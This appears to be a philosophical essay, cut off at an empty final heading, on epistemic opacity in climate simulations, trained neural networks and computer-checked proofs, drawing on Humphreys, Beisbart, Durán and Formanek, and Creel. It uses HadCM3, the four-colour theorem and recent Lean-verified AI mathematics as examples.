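# Opacity and computational complexity in explanations of computer simulations and machine-learning models

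## What do simulations and trained networks compute, and what would it mean to explain a result?

Opacity, in the philosophy of science, is the difficulty of knowing and understanding why a computation gave the outcome it did. Paul Humphreys did most to bring the term into the debate about computer simulations, arguing in 2004 that nobody can inspect most of the steps between a simulation's start and its end. Philosophers and computer scientists have since applied it to machine learning, where programs classify images or predict the shapes of proteins using millions of numbers that no person chose. Much of the philosophical work is about what opacity is and whether it stops people from learning anything. Computational complexity theory measures how much time and memory a problem requires, so it might make precise the complaint that a computation has too many steps to follow.

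### Stepping a model through time

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* defines a computer simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that explores the approximate behaviour of a mathematical model step by step. The program takes the state of a system at time t, meaning the value of every variable, and calculates the state at t+1. It uses that state to calculate the next, and repeats this until the run ends. Many models consist of differential equations, which describe continuous change and often have no solution that can be written as a formula. Programmers replace these with equations for small steps in time and space, and the run approximates the solution.

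Some simulations have no equations for the whole system. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation puts members of two groups on a chessboard and lets anyone with too few neighbours of their own group move to a free square. Although the rule is simple, Schelling was surprised that mixed boards became fully segregated even when the agents had only a mild preference for their own group.

Climate models are at the other end of the scale. HadCM3, the third version of the Hadley Centre Coupled Model, is a 1999 model from the Met Office, Britain's national weather service. It joins a model of the atmosphere to one of the ocean and was one of the major models in the third and fourth assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Newer models have largely replaced it, but research groups still use it because it runs fast. In *The BRIDGE HadCM3 family of climate models*, Valdes,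 Armstrong and colleagues (2017) describe the version they maintain at the University of Bristol. The atmosphere has 96 by 73 grid points on each of 19 levels and advances in 30-minute steps. The ocean has 288 by 144 points on each of 20 levels and advances in one-hour steps. The two exchange information once per simulated day.

In *The simulation of SST, sea ice extents and ocean heat transports*, Gordon, Cooper and Senior (2000) ran the original model for over 400 simulated years from observed starting conditions to see whether its climate would stay realistic without artificial corrections. It did, with the average sea surface temperature drifting by less than 0.009 °C per century. At one atmospheric step per half-hour, 400 years of 365 days take 7,008,000 steps. A person who checked one step every second, eight hours a day, would need 243 working days, or about a year with weekends off.

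That total seems manageable only because it counts the planet's whole atmosphere as a single item. Each step updates 133,152 grid points, so at one point per second the same checker would need roughly 130,000 working years for the atmosphere alone. Even a single point involves a lot of arithmetic, since the radiation scheme alone handles six short-wave and eight long-wave bands. The Bristol version simulates 47 years a day on 16 processor cores, so it finishes the whole run in under nine days.

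Modellers also have to invent simple rules, called parameterisations, to stand in for processes too small for the grid. An atmospheric cell measures about 417 by 278 kilometres at the Equator, according to the Met Office's *HadCM3* page, and clouds are far smaller. In HadCM3, a cloud forms in a cell when the average moisture plus one standard deviation passes a set threshold of relative humidity. Modellers treat the Strait of Gibraltar similarly. The model's Mediterranean has no dynamic connection to the Atlantic, so the program mixes the water on either side down to 1,200 metres, which Valdes and colleagues call a "diffusive pipe".

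Factors unrelated to climate also affect a climate simulation's results. Valdes and colleagues mention a correction to the code of HadCM3. Without it, some compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, produce an error of up to 0.75 °C in the average surface air temperature. Someone who knew all the physics in HadCM3 but nothing about compilers could not have explained that error.

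### A function fitted to data

A neural network is a mathematical function made by chaining many small functions together. Each small function, or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed non-linear activation function to the sum. The neuron's value is σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …), where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and σ is the activation function. Most networks also add a constant to each sum. Neurons form layers, and in feed-forward networks, the standard case, numbers pass in one direction from the input through each layer to the output. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each animal on a list.

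The designers choose the number of neurons and the way they connect. They leave the weights to a learning algorithm. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, set out the usual procedure, which starts from random weights and a stock of examples with known answers. A loss function measures how far the network's answer lies from the right one. The algorithm then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, one step for one weight is

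new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε · ∂L/∂wᵢ

where L is the loss, ∂L/∂wᵢ is the slope of the loss as wᵢ varies, and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent.

For example, a network with a single weight w might compute wx. If w starts at 0.5 and the only training example has the input 2 and the correct answer 3, the network first answers 1. With squared error, the loss is 4 and its slope is −8, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 1.3. The network now answers 2.6, and the loss drops to 0.16. Real training repeats this over many examples and for all the weights together, and the slope for any one weight depends on the current values of the others. *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science* (Buijsman and Durán, 2024) puts the number of weights in the millions for a typical model and in the trillions for the largest networks.

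Once training stops, the weights no longer change, and the trained network is a fixed function that gives one output for each input. We can therefore ask about two computations, the long one that produced the weights and the short one that turns a given photograph into a label. Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system whose state is the list of weights, which makes a training run look much like a simulation. Labelling a photograph has no counterpart to simulated time. It takes a single pass through the layers, usually in a fraction of a second.

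Simulations and networks also differ in what their parts represent, which matters for explanation. A number inside HadCM3 has a meaning its programmers gave it, such as the air temperature over one patch of the Pacific. Buijsman and Durán point out that a machine-learning model contains no explicit representation of physical quantities, with an exception for neuroscience, where an artificial neuron can stand for a real one. A researcher can examine every weight of a trained network and still not know what any of them represents.

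A single model can also combine the two kinds of computation. In a 2018 study that Buijsman and Durán discuss, Rasp and colleagues trained a network to replace a climate model's parameterisations, using examples generated by a slower physical model. The network predicted accurately for conditions like those in its training data but failed when the sea surface was more than 4 °C warmer. It relied on a function learned from its examples, without the equations that the physical model could still use in a warmer climate.

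### Three things to explain

In a 2000 study by Gregory and Lowe, the climate model HadCM3 predicted a global average sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, uses this case to distinguish between output, outcome and result, which are often confused in ordinary talk. The output is the number 0.44. The outcome is a statement about the model, namely that the sea rises by that much in HadCM3. The result is what scientists conclude about the real sea. Someone who asks for an explanation may want any of several things.

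One question is why this run gave this outcome. Beisbart identifies three levels at which an answer could start. A physical explanation would follow currents through the computer's circuits. A computational explanation would follow the additions and multiplications in the order the algorithm specifies. A representational explanation would stay within the model, for example deriving the final state of a model climate from its initial state and the model's laws, on the assumption that the program solves the equations well enough. He thinks people can manage only the representational explanation, because the other two involve far too much detail. For a trained network, the same question might be why it labelled a picture of a panda "gibbon" after somebody altered a few pixels. Physical and computational explanations are available here too, but the representational kind that Beisbart relies on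 for simulations mostly is not, because nobody specified what the network's weights represent.

An explanation can also cover how the model works in general. An engineer who wants to know whether a network is safe to use needs more than an explanation of its output for one image of a panda. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that safety requires understanding how a trained system functions as a whole, and that researchers should look for its functional organisation with strategies borrowed from the life sciences. Climate modellers have built up comparable knowledge of HadCM3 over the years. Valdes and colleagues list as one of the model's advantages that many studies have classified its biases and skill, so users know where to trust it. However, much of that knowledge is about what the model does, and even a complete catalogue of its biases need not explain what causes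 them.

The last request is for an explanation of why the world behaves as the model predicts. Buijsman and Durán, following Srećković and colleagues, call this a phenomenon explanation and contrast it with a process explanation, which covers the steps behind a particular prediction. Having one kind of explanation does not guarantee having the other. In HadCM3, the mixing rule is a large part of why the Atlantic near Gibraltar is as salty as it is, whereas the real Atlantic gets this salt from heavy, salty water flowing out through the strait. Similarly, Perrakis and Sixma, whom Buijsman and Durán quote, observe that AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts how proteins fold, can accurately predict the fold of a single haemoglobin chain, although in nature the chain would never take this shape without its partner chains and the iron-bearing haem group. The network therefore cannot be reaching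 its correct prediction by the same process through which the protein folds.

### Having an explanation and understanding it

A person can know the correct explanation of a simulation result without understanding why the result occurred. Beisbart holds that knowing why the sea rises by 0.44 metres in HadCM3 is not very hard. One needs to know the initial state, the model's equations and the fact that the program solves them properly, and one can take all of this on a colleague's word. Understanding why also requires a set of abilities, which Beisbart borrows from the philosopher Alison Hills. A person who understands can follow the explanation, restate it, and reason from it to the outcome and back, and she can do the same for slightly different cases. For example, she could work out how far the sea would rise if the modellers changed the rule for clouds, or what they would have to change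 to get a rise of 0.32 metres. Climate scientists cannot answer such questions just by thinking about them.

Beisbart uses an imaginary super-scientist called Susan to argue that merely knowing the steps of a simulation would not help much. Susan knows every relevant computation and has checked each one. She knows, say, that a variable v exceeds 1 at some step, and that one step earlier v exceeded 0.8 while two other variables exceeded 0.1. She may still fail to see that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, and she may have no idea what would have followed from an arithmetic error. Some philosophers do not accept that understanding goes beyond knowledge of an explanation, and a sceptic could answer that Susan simply lacks one more piece of knowledge, about what depends on what. Either way, she needs something that a complete and verified list of steps does not give her.

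There is a similar dispute about neural networks. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that networks are explainable in senses philosophers of science already use, and treat interpretability as a separate matter. One of those senses is the deductive-nomological account, which says that we explain an event by deriving it from laws and starting conditions. One can derive a network's label from the input and the full list of weights, so by that standard an explanation is always available. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, denies that these accounts apply to deep networks as they would to any natural phenomenon, and argues for pursuing understandable AI instead of explainable AI. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, likewise describe interpretability, roughly, as the degree to which people understand a learning algorithm. Even if a derivation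 with a billion multiplications counts as an explanation, it is of little use to a doctor or a loan applicant.

An obvious way to find out what would have happened under different conditions is to change something and run the program again, as climate scientists routinely do. Beisbart replies that the extra runs take a great deal of computing time, that they give a mostly qualitative feel for the model, and that a method can be opaque even if understanding it is only difficult, not impossible. The point about computing time is persuasive for HadCM3, where simulating another 400 years takes another week or more. It is much weaker for a trained network, which can classify an altered photograph at once. The difficulty there is the number of possible alterations. A black-and-white image of only 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰, and a claim such as "these ten pixels determined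 the classification" applies to an enormous number of them.

When a computation has too many steps for a person to follow, it is not obvious what the person loses. They could lose the explanation of a single outcome, the account of how the model works, what they could learn about the world from the model, or just their understanding of an explanation that has already been given. It is also unclear whether anyone can measure the loss.

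## What does it mean to call a computation opaque?

Definitions of opacity differ on what a person lacks when a computation is opaque to her. The earliest definitions in this debate concern whether she knows the steps. Later ones concern whether she can check the steps, or whether she understands why they lead to the outcome.

### Knowing every relevant step

Humphreys applied the term "opaque" to simulations in his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* and defined it for processes in general in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Under his definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

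A ten-line program is opaque in Humphreys's sense to someone who has never read it, but stops being opaque once she reads it. Studying an essentially opaque process does not remove its opacity. Humphreys thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to people, because the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group could reproduce or understand them in practice. He places the turning point in the mid-1940s, when scientists first ran such calculations on electronic computers.

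Large calculations existed before then. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, on the blog digressionsimpressions, describes the mathematical tables that Prony organised during the French Revolution. Each human computer did a small part without needing to understand the rest, but the mathematician in charge could in principle check every step. Charles Babbage modelled his calculating engine on this arrangement. Humphreys accepts that modern research teams also divide work so that no member understands all of it, but he thinks the opacity of computational science has a very different source.

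Humphreys's definition of opacity depends on the phrase "epistemically relevant", but he says little about what it means. He notes that relevance varies with the kind of process, and that one reader of a proof may need a step that another finds trivial. Beisbart argues that a simulation does not turn out to be opaque under this definition, whether its elements are taken to be large or small. Large elements, such as the state of the whole model at one time, are clearly relevant, but a scientist can know them because there are few of them and they appear in the output. If the elements are single additions, nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that every one is relevant, since Humphreys himself says that leaving out detail can improve understanding.

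The dilemma is weaker for someone who wants to know whether a run is correct. Until the compiler fault in HadCM3 showed up in its temperatures, nobody had a reason to single out the arithmetic responsible. A person checking for errors therefore has to treat every addition as relevant, unlike someone who wants to know why the model's sea level rises. Beisbart also thinks relevance depends on the aim of an investigation, but he warns against letting each agent's interests determine it, since a simulation would then stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about its steps.

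Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, in effect make correctness the aim. They treat the computation as a justification, an argument from premises to a conclusion, and count its steps as the relevant elements. On their definition, a process is opaque to an agent who cannot access and survey all of those steps. She might fail because the computer produces and discards steps faster than she can take them in. Even with a full record, she might be unable to check each step against the rules.

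Their example of a transparent process is a program that prints "hello world", written in machine code by someone who understands the processor's circuits. She can justify everything the machine does, and she may even treat a half-adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits, as a single step because she already knows how it works. Beisbart agrees that this version avoids his dilemma, since nobody could check all of a large simulation by hand, however they divided it into steps.

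The definition is less exact than it looks. Durán and Formanek call a justification surveyable if it has finite length and someone can check it in finite time. Taken literally, that includes every run that ends, even the 400-year HadCM3 run whose atmosphere would take a person 130,000 working years to check. They add that the permitted time depends on the agent. "Impossible", in the definition of essential opacity, also needs interpreting. It cannot mean logically impossible, because a person could check every step without contradiction. Durán and Formanek settle for a common-sense reading, on which people's time, space and mental capacities limit what is possible. On this reading HadCM3 is opaque and "hello world" is not, as expected, but the point between them where opacity begins remains undefined.

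### Proofs that nobody has read through

Durán and Formanek took the idea of surveyability from a dispute about mathematics. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) explains the strategy behind proofs of the theorem. Mathematicians suppose that some map needs a fifth colour and consider the smallest such map. They then list small arrangements of regions, called configurations, at least one of which must appear in the map. This list is called an unavoidable set. Finally, they show that every configuration on the list is reducible, meaning that if four colours suffice for the map without it, they also suffice for the map with it. The smallest map that needs five colours would then need only four, so no such map exists.

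Alfred Kempe published a proof of this kind in 1879, using six configurations. Percy Heawood noticed 11 years later that the argument failed for a region with five neighbours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken succeeded in 1976 with 1,482 configurations, using computers to show that each was reducible.

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand, and he argued that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-color theorem was not. If so, belief in the theorem rests partly on evidence that computers are reliable, an unusual ground for a mathematical claim. Secco and Pereira (2017) describe how the dispute that followed took up Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments.

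Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Nobody rejects a proof because students have trouble with it. He also held that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the configurations, using a computer. On this view, the computer extends what a mathematician can check.

The history does not suggest that checking proofs by hand is especially safe. Appel and Haken's proof also had a manual part. *When is a computer proof a proof?* (Paulson, 2023) reports that this part involved investigating about ten thousand neighbourhoods and that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of the work, yet nobody seemed worried about errors there. Kempe's mistake survived for over a decade in a proof that any mathematician could read. Tymoczko could accept all this, because his claim was about what kind of evidence supports the theorem, not how strong that evidence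 is.

Mathematicians who trust the computer can still be dissatisfied with the proof of the four-colour theorem. A team simplified the proof in 1997 to 633 configurations, and another team published a new one in March 2026 with 8,202. The larger list leads to a much faster way of colouring maps, but Carsten Thomassen, who worked on the new proof, told Quanta Magazine that he would like a proof without a computer. He has no doubt that the theorem is true, but he is still looking for a simpler explanation of why four colours are enough.

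Appel and Haken's programs dealt with one theorem, whereas a proof assistant is a program that can check any proof written in its formal language. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that in Lean, one such assistant, a small piece of code called the kernel tests the proof against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written the kernel in several languages, so they can compare the versions, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another.

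On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean versions, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Some of the manuscripts are hard even for specialists. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript about a favourite problem of his.

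A more extreme case came in November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. He released roughly 17 million lines of Lean code in place of a written proof. Hindustan Times reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in it. If the checker is correct, mathematicians have a checked proof that no person has surveyed. Reading the code at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 working days, even without checking whether each line was right.

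People still have to survey the formal statements, because Lean does not check whether they mean what readers think they mean. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The written argument can also differ from the checked one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge studied OpenAI's earlier solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution, but a mathematician who worked through the paper would be surveying a different argument from the one Lean checked.

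The mathematician Benjamin Friedman takes a stricter view of such proofs. He believes claims that Lean has verified, but in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this belief basically an appeal to authority. He says he does not know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. By that standard, hardly anyone knows that a climate model's program solves its equations properly. Durán and Formanek reject the standard for simulations because they think a sufficiently reliable process can justify belief in its results even if nobody follows it step by step.

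### From checking to understanding

Beisbart thinks that Durán and Formanek's definition of opacity identifies a real problem, but one that modellers already know as verification, the task of showing that a program solves its equations correctly. Nobody can do this by hand for a large simulation, so modellers test the program on problems whose solutions they already know. If opacity meant only that verification by hand is impossible, the term would be redundant. Such a definition would also tie opacity to one cause, when a simulation may be hard to understand for several reasons.

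His main counterexample is Susan, the super-scientist who has checked every step. Nothing is opaque to her in Durán and Formanek's sense, but she may still not see how the steps are connected or what would have followed from an error.

The claim about connections is open to challenge. To check that a variable should exceed 1 at some step, Susan must apply the rule that produces it from earlier values, so she presumably knows what it depends on at that step. The claim about what would have happened is harder to challenge. If one value had been different, thousands of later values might have changed too, and she would have to work through a new run to find out how, because she cannot learn this by checking the actual run.

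In 2017, Ramón Alvarado and Humphreys proposed a definition that comes closer to what Beisbart wants. They called a representation opaque if people cannot scrutinise, analyse, interpret and understand the states it describes or the rules that lead from one state to the next. Beisbart objects that some simulations are hard to understand even though their states and rules are clear. In John Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid is either alive or dead, and a simple rule about its neighbours determines whether it will be alive at the next step. The rule is easy to learn, but it is often very hard to see why a particular pattern arises. Schelling's model of segregation also has a simple rule, and its outcome surprised Schelling himself.

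Beisbart starts from the ordinary meaning of "opaque". An application of a method, such as one run of a simulation, is opaque to the extent that average scientists find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. A method is opaque to the extent that its typical applications are. He has in mind scientists who have built the program and run it for the first time, so they know its variables, its model and how the program implements the model. He limits the definition to typical applications to exclude special cases, such as starting conditions so symmetrical that a formula gives the answer.

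Beisbart bases his view that people struggle to understand HadCM3's sea-level rise on six abilities that Hills requires for understanding why. If p is the outcome and q its explanation, a person who understands why p can

1. follow an explanation of p that someone else gives;
2. explain p in her own words;
3. conclude from q that p is true, or probably true;
4. conclude from a slightly different q what would happen instead of p;
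5. give the explanation q when told that p;
6. give the right explanation when told of an outcome slightly different from p.

In the HadCM3 case, p is the rise of 0.44 metres, and q consists of the model's initial state, its equations and the fact that the program solves them well enough. Beisbart thinks that someone who knows q gets the first, second, third and fifth abilities with little effort. She can infer 0.44 metres from the equations because she already has the computer's result for the actual cloud rule. The fourth and sixth abilities require inferences about cases that the computer has not run, such as a slightly different cloud rule. For those cases she has no solution to the equations and cannot do the arithmetic herself.

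Beisbart gives the steps of a computation less importance than Humphreys or Durán and Formanek do. If a climate scientist could reliably predict how changes to HadCM3 would affect the sea level it simulates, the model would not be opaque to her in Beisbart's sense, even if she had checked almost none of its computations.

### Do more runs remove opacity?

Scientists can change a model and run it again, which seems to give them the abilities that Beisbart says they lack. He replies that reruns take too much computing time. On that reasoning, a faster computer makes a model less opaque even if nobody has learned anything new about how it works. Beisbart cites a measurement in which a low-resolution version of HadCM3 took about four hours of processor time for each simulated month. At that rate, 400 years would take 800 days, but the Bristol group's computers simulate 400 years in under nine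 days.

A study he mentions in passing supports him better. In 2007 Collins and colleagues changed several parameters of a climate model, including one for how substances spread through the ocean, to understand how such changes affect future warming. The runs showed only small changes in global temperature and in how efficiently the ocean takes up heat. The researchers then wrote that the next stage would be to understand why. They had the altered models and the outcome of each, but they did not think this amounted to understanding.

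Johannes Lenhard suggests, more promisingly, that scientists can train themselves by running a model many times and looking at pictures of what it does. Eventually they can predict the effect of a change without another run. Beisbart accepts that this helps but points out that the predictions are mostly qualitative. A scientist may learn that rainfall increases with some parameter without learning by how much. She would also have to practise on other kinds of change, such as hardware faults, to predict their effects.

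His definition gives another answer because it measures difficulty for scientists who have just run the program for the first time. More than two decades of work with HadCM3 have therefore helped its users overcome some of the model's opacity, but have not made it less opaque in his sense. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it is less useful for judging how well a particular group understands the model it uses today.

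If a scientist and her computer count as one agent, that agent can answer questions about altered models by running them. In his reply to Tymoczko, Teller similarly treated the computer as part of the mathematician's equipment. Beisbart mentions the possibility of a combined agent but does not decide whether the idea is right or what opacity would mean for such an agent. The Collins study suggests that a list of reruns is not enough for a scientist alone to gain understanding, and it would not obviously be enough for the pair.

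### Degrees of opacity and the nature of the agent

Under Humphreys's definitions, a process is either opaque to a person or not. A single relevant step that she could never know would make it essentially opaque to her, however many others she knew. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees. The same simulation can be more opaque to one person than to another, and less opaque to the same person after she has studied it. She can reduce even essential opacity, but only down to a limit set by what she is capable of knowing.

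San Pedro's example is a pendulum of length L. If θ is its angle from the vertical and g is the acceleration due to gravity, its motion obeys

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

Standard methods do not solve this equation, so a computer usually approximates the solution step by step. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Replacing one with the other gives an equation with a simple solution,

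θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t)

where θ₀ is the angle at which someone releases the pendulum. San Pedro considers this fully transparent. It also gives a person the abilities that Beisbart asks for. She can see from the formula that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, and she does not have to run anything.

The substitution that makes the model more transparent also makes it less accurate. At 10 degrees the error is only about half a per cent, but a pendulum released at 90 degrees takes about 18% longer to complete a swing than the formula predicts. San Pedro recognises that a simplification can make a model less opaque but also more uncertain, so modellers have to balance the two.

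One might object that the example cannot show that a simulation can be transparent, because once there is a formula, there is no longer a simulation. San Pedro answers that "simulation" can also mean the whole practice of choosing a model, simplifying it, calculating and displaying the results. The "hello world" program avoids this dispute over the meaning of "simulation", at least for computations in general, because it runs on a computer and a person can justify every step.

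He takes more seriously the worry that the opacity may simply have moved into the expert knowledge behind the simplification. This is not much of a problem for the pendulum, because any physics student can check when sin θ is close to θ. HadCM3's rule for mixing water at Gibraltar is harder to assess. The rule means the program doesn't have to simulate the flow through the strait, but anyone who wants to understand the model's Atlantic has to understand why the modellers chose that rule and that depth.

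All these definitions refer to an agent, whether a particular person, a human being or an average scientist. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that they leave out some cases of opacity. Other accounts attribute opacity to an agent's lack of technical skill, failure to follow good practice or natural limits. Alvarado claims that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from an agent's limitations and does not change when those limitations change. He calls such cases agent-neutral and agent-independent.

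The number of steps alone cannot make a computation opaque independently of the agent. An agent who checked one grid point per nanosecond would finish the atmospheric part of HadCM3's 400-year run in about 16 minutes. She could survey the run, though it is far too long for us. An agent-independent obstacle would have to remain however fast she worked and however much she could remember. Beisbart's definition would not separate the two kinds of obstacle, since both make it difficult for average scientists to understand the outcome.

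## Where does the opacity come from in simulations and in machine learning?

Boge and Grünke, in *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, test whether opacity depends on the agent by imagining a version of Laplace's demon that knows a program's code and inputs and calculates vastly faster than any person. Whatever would stay hidden from this demon is fundamentally opaque, while opacity that affects only slower agents is contingent. The demon can follow every step of a simulation because the code determines them all. It can also follow the training of a neural network if it has the training data and the starting weights.

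Their formal definitions are looser than the demon test. Humphreys's definition of essential opacity requires that a person cannot know every relevant step, while theirs requires only that she never does. By their definition, a ten-line program would be essentially opaque to an owner who never read it. The demon test is a better guide because it concerns what the demon could find out. If the demon could follow both kinds of computation, people's trouble with them must come from how long the computations are, how their parts interact and how people build them.

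### Steps and paths

Creel argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed, which Humphreys sometimes treats as the problem, need not make a computation opaque. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, but a programmer can read the log afterwards. The length of the code is a harder problem. Boge and Grünke's main example is the simulation software for ATLAS, an experiment at CERN's particle collider. It can involve about a million lines of code, and they estimate that translation into machine instructions could turn these into 100 million. At one line per second for eight hours a day, a person would read the source code in 35 working days and the machine code in about 14 years. A run also executes many of the lines repeatedly.

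Branches make a program large in another way, by multiplying the paths through it. At a yes-or-no branch, the program tests a condition and does one of two things, as when HadCM3 forms a cloud if the moisture in a cell passes a threshold. One branch allows two paths, and each further independent branch doubles the number, so n branches allow 2ⁿ paths. Twenty branches give 1,048,576 paths, which a person could list in 36 working days at one per second. Thirty give over a billion, which would take nearly 150 years to list at the same working pace. One level of HadCM3's atmosphere has 7,008 grid points. If each could have a cloud or not, independently of the rest, the number of possible cloud patterns would have 2,110 digits.

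The number of paths matters to someone who wants to know how the program behaves in general. It does not measure the work of checking one outcome, because a single run follows only one path. Creel argues that tracing a few paths is not enough to understand the program's general behavior, since the easiest path to trace may be the one that stops at once with an error message. Nobody can trace all the paths either. She thinks a person needs to know how the parts of the program relate to each other.

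Even a huge number of paths can be easy to understand. Thirty switches that each control their own lamp have over a billion settings, but thirty short facts describe them all. Understanding becomes harder when the effect of one switch depends on the positions of the others, because there may then be no description much shorter than a full table. Climate models have this problem. A cloud in one cell changes how much sunlight reaches the surface below, which affects evaporation and so the moisture that later reaches neighbouring cells.

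### Unsolved equations and divided work

According to Boge and Grünke, Kaminski and colleagues trace the opacity of simulations to social, technological and mathematical sources. They distinguish two mathematical sources. The problem itself can be hard to grasp, as with a differential equation that nobody can solve, and the code that scientists write to get around it can also be hard to follow.

Stein and Raidl explain why many models have no exact solution. Mathematicians usually derive a formula for how a system changes by holding the constraints on it fixed. In a population of predators and prey, the number of prey limits how often each predator can hunt successfully, but each successful hunt reduces that number. The constraint therefore changes with the behaviour it constrains. Mathematicians can still describe the sizes of the two populations, but not the fate of each animal.

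A formula does not always make a model easy to anticipate. Stein and Raidl give the example of the logistic map, a model of a population in which

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ)

where xₙ is the population in generation n, as a fraction of the maximum, and r is the growth rate. With r = 4, a population that starts at 0.51 stands at 0.530 after ten generations, while one that starts at 0.52 stands at 0.996. For this value of r there is an exact solution, xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀). Nobody could guess the tenth generation by looking at the formula, but it does show why small differences matter. Each generation doubles the angle inside the sine, so after ten generations a small error in the angle is 1,024 times as large. A person can understand why a system is so sensitive and still need a computer to find out what it will do.

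Social opacity arises because scientists build on work they did not do. Too many people have written parts of the ATLAS software for anyone to ask them all what they meant, and Boge and Grünke describe its documentation as usually sloppy. Technological opacity is similar, since few physicists know how their processors work. Boge and Grünke doubt that either kind is unique to computing. Richard Feynman, for example, admitted that he had never thoroughly understood Freeman Dyson's proofs of why Feynman's own diagrams worked.

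Dividing the work can also make a program clearer. Around 250,000 lines of the ATLAS code are specific to its simulations, and they come with manuals and some 70,000 lines of comments. A physicist can read these to learn what a colleague's module does without repeating the colleague's work. Kaminski and colleagues are less hopeful, because relying on colleagues and tools can introduce new opacity. Boge and Grünke accept this but think that skilled groups can make the remaining opacity almost negligible.

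### Is bad programming to blame?

Humphreys thinks that most computational science is essentially opaque to people because of human limitations. In *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, Newman argues instead that simulations are opaque because their developers fail to follow good software engineering practice. These failures build up technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in a program cause for whoever maintains it later. Newman thinks this debt also explains confirmation holism, where scientists can test a complex model only as a whole because they cannot tell which part is responsible for a success or failure.

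According to Creel's summary of Lenhard and Eric Winsberg, modellers build climate models gradually, adding submodels for sea ice, vegetation or clouds and adjusting the rest to fit. They also add kludges, local fixes that make the program work but have no basis in theory. Lenhard and Winsberg would call a model transparent if scientists could say how much each submodel contributes to its successes and failures. They believe that for some climate models, no method can determine this.

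The ATLAS software gives Newman some support. Its developers test modules separately and together, and run one of their testing systems every day. Boge and Grünke conclude that particle physicists understand a good deal about how the parts of their simulations interact. But better programming habits would not remove a difference that they also point out. Particle physicists have controlled experiments and a single well-tested theory to build on, while climate scientists mostly have to observe the climate as it is and start from more varied assumptions.

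Careful practice is also a good way to find errors. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same quantity with two standard software packages. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that nobody in the field had known about.

But even a well-written program can take a great many steps to run. If expert engineers rewrote HadCM3, it would still update 133,152 grid points at every atmospheric step. Simple code can also produce unexpected results. Schelling's segregation model needs only a few lines, and its outcome surprised him. Newman explains well why scientists cannot tell which submodel caused an error, but not why outcomes are hard to understand when the code is simple. Humphreys's appeal to the number of steps does not explain why users can know the parts of one simulation much better than those of another of similar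 length.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency that this dispute tends to treat as one. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in a particular run, with particular hardware and data. She argues that a person can have any one of these without the others.

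The compiler fault in HadCM3 is a failure of run transparency. Creel's own example is a telescope carried by a balloon, where cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data. Reading the code would not reveal this. Her other example is software that predicts whether a defendant will offend again, partly from the number of earlier arrests. If police arrest members of one group more often for the same crimes, the scores will be biased, and a person can't see why without knowing how the data were produced.

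Kludges mainly damage functional transparency, because they can change the algorithm a climate model actually runs. The modellers at least started with an algorithm they chose. Creel notes that a neural network's engineers know the learning algorithm and, in a smaller network, can follow the numbers from neuron to neuron. But they have never known the rule the trained network uses to classify images.

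### What learning adds

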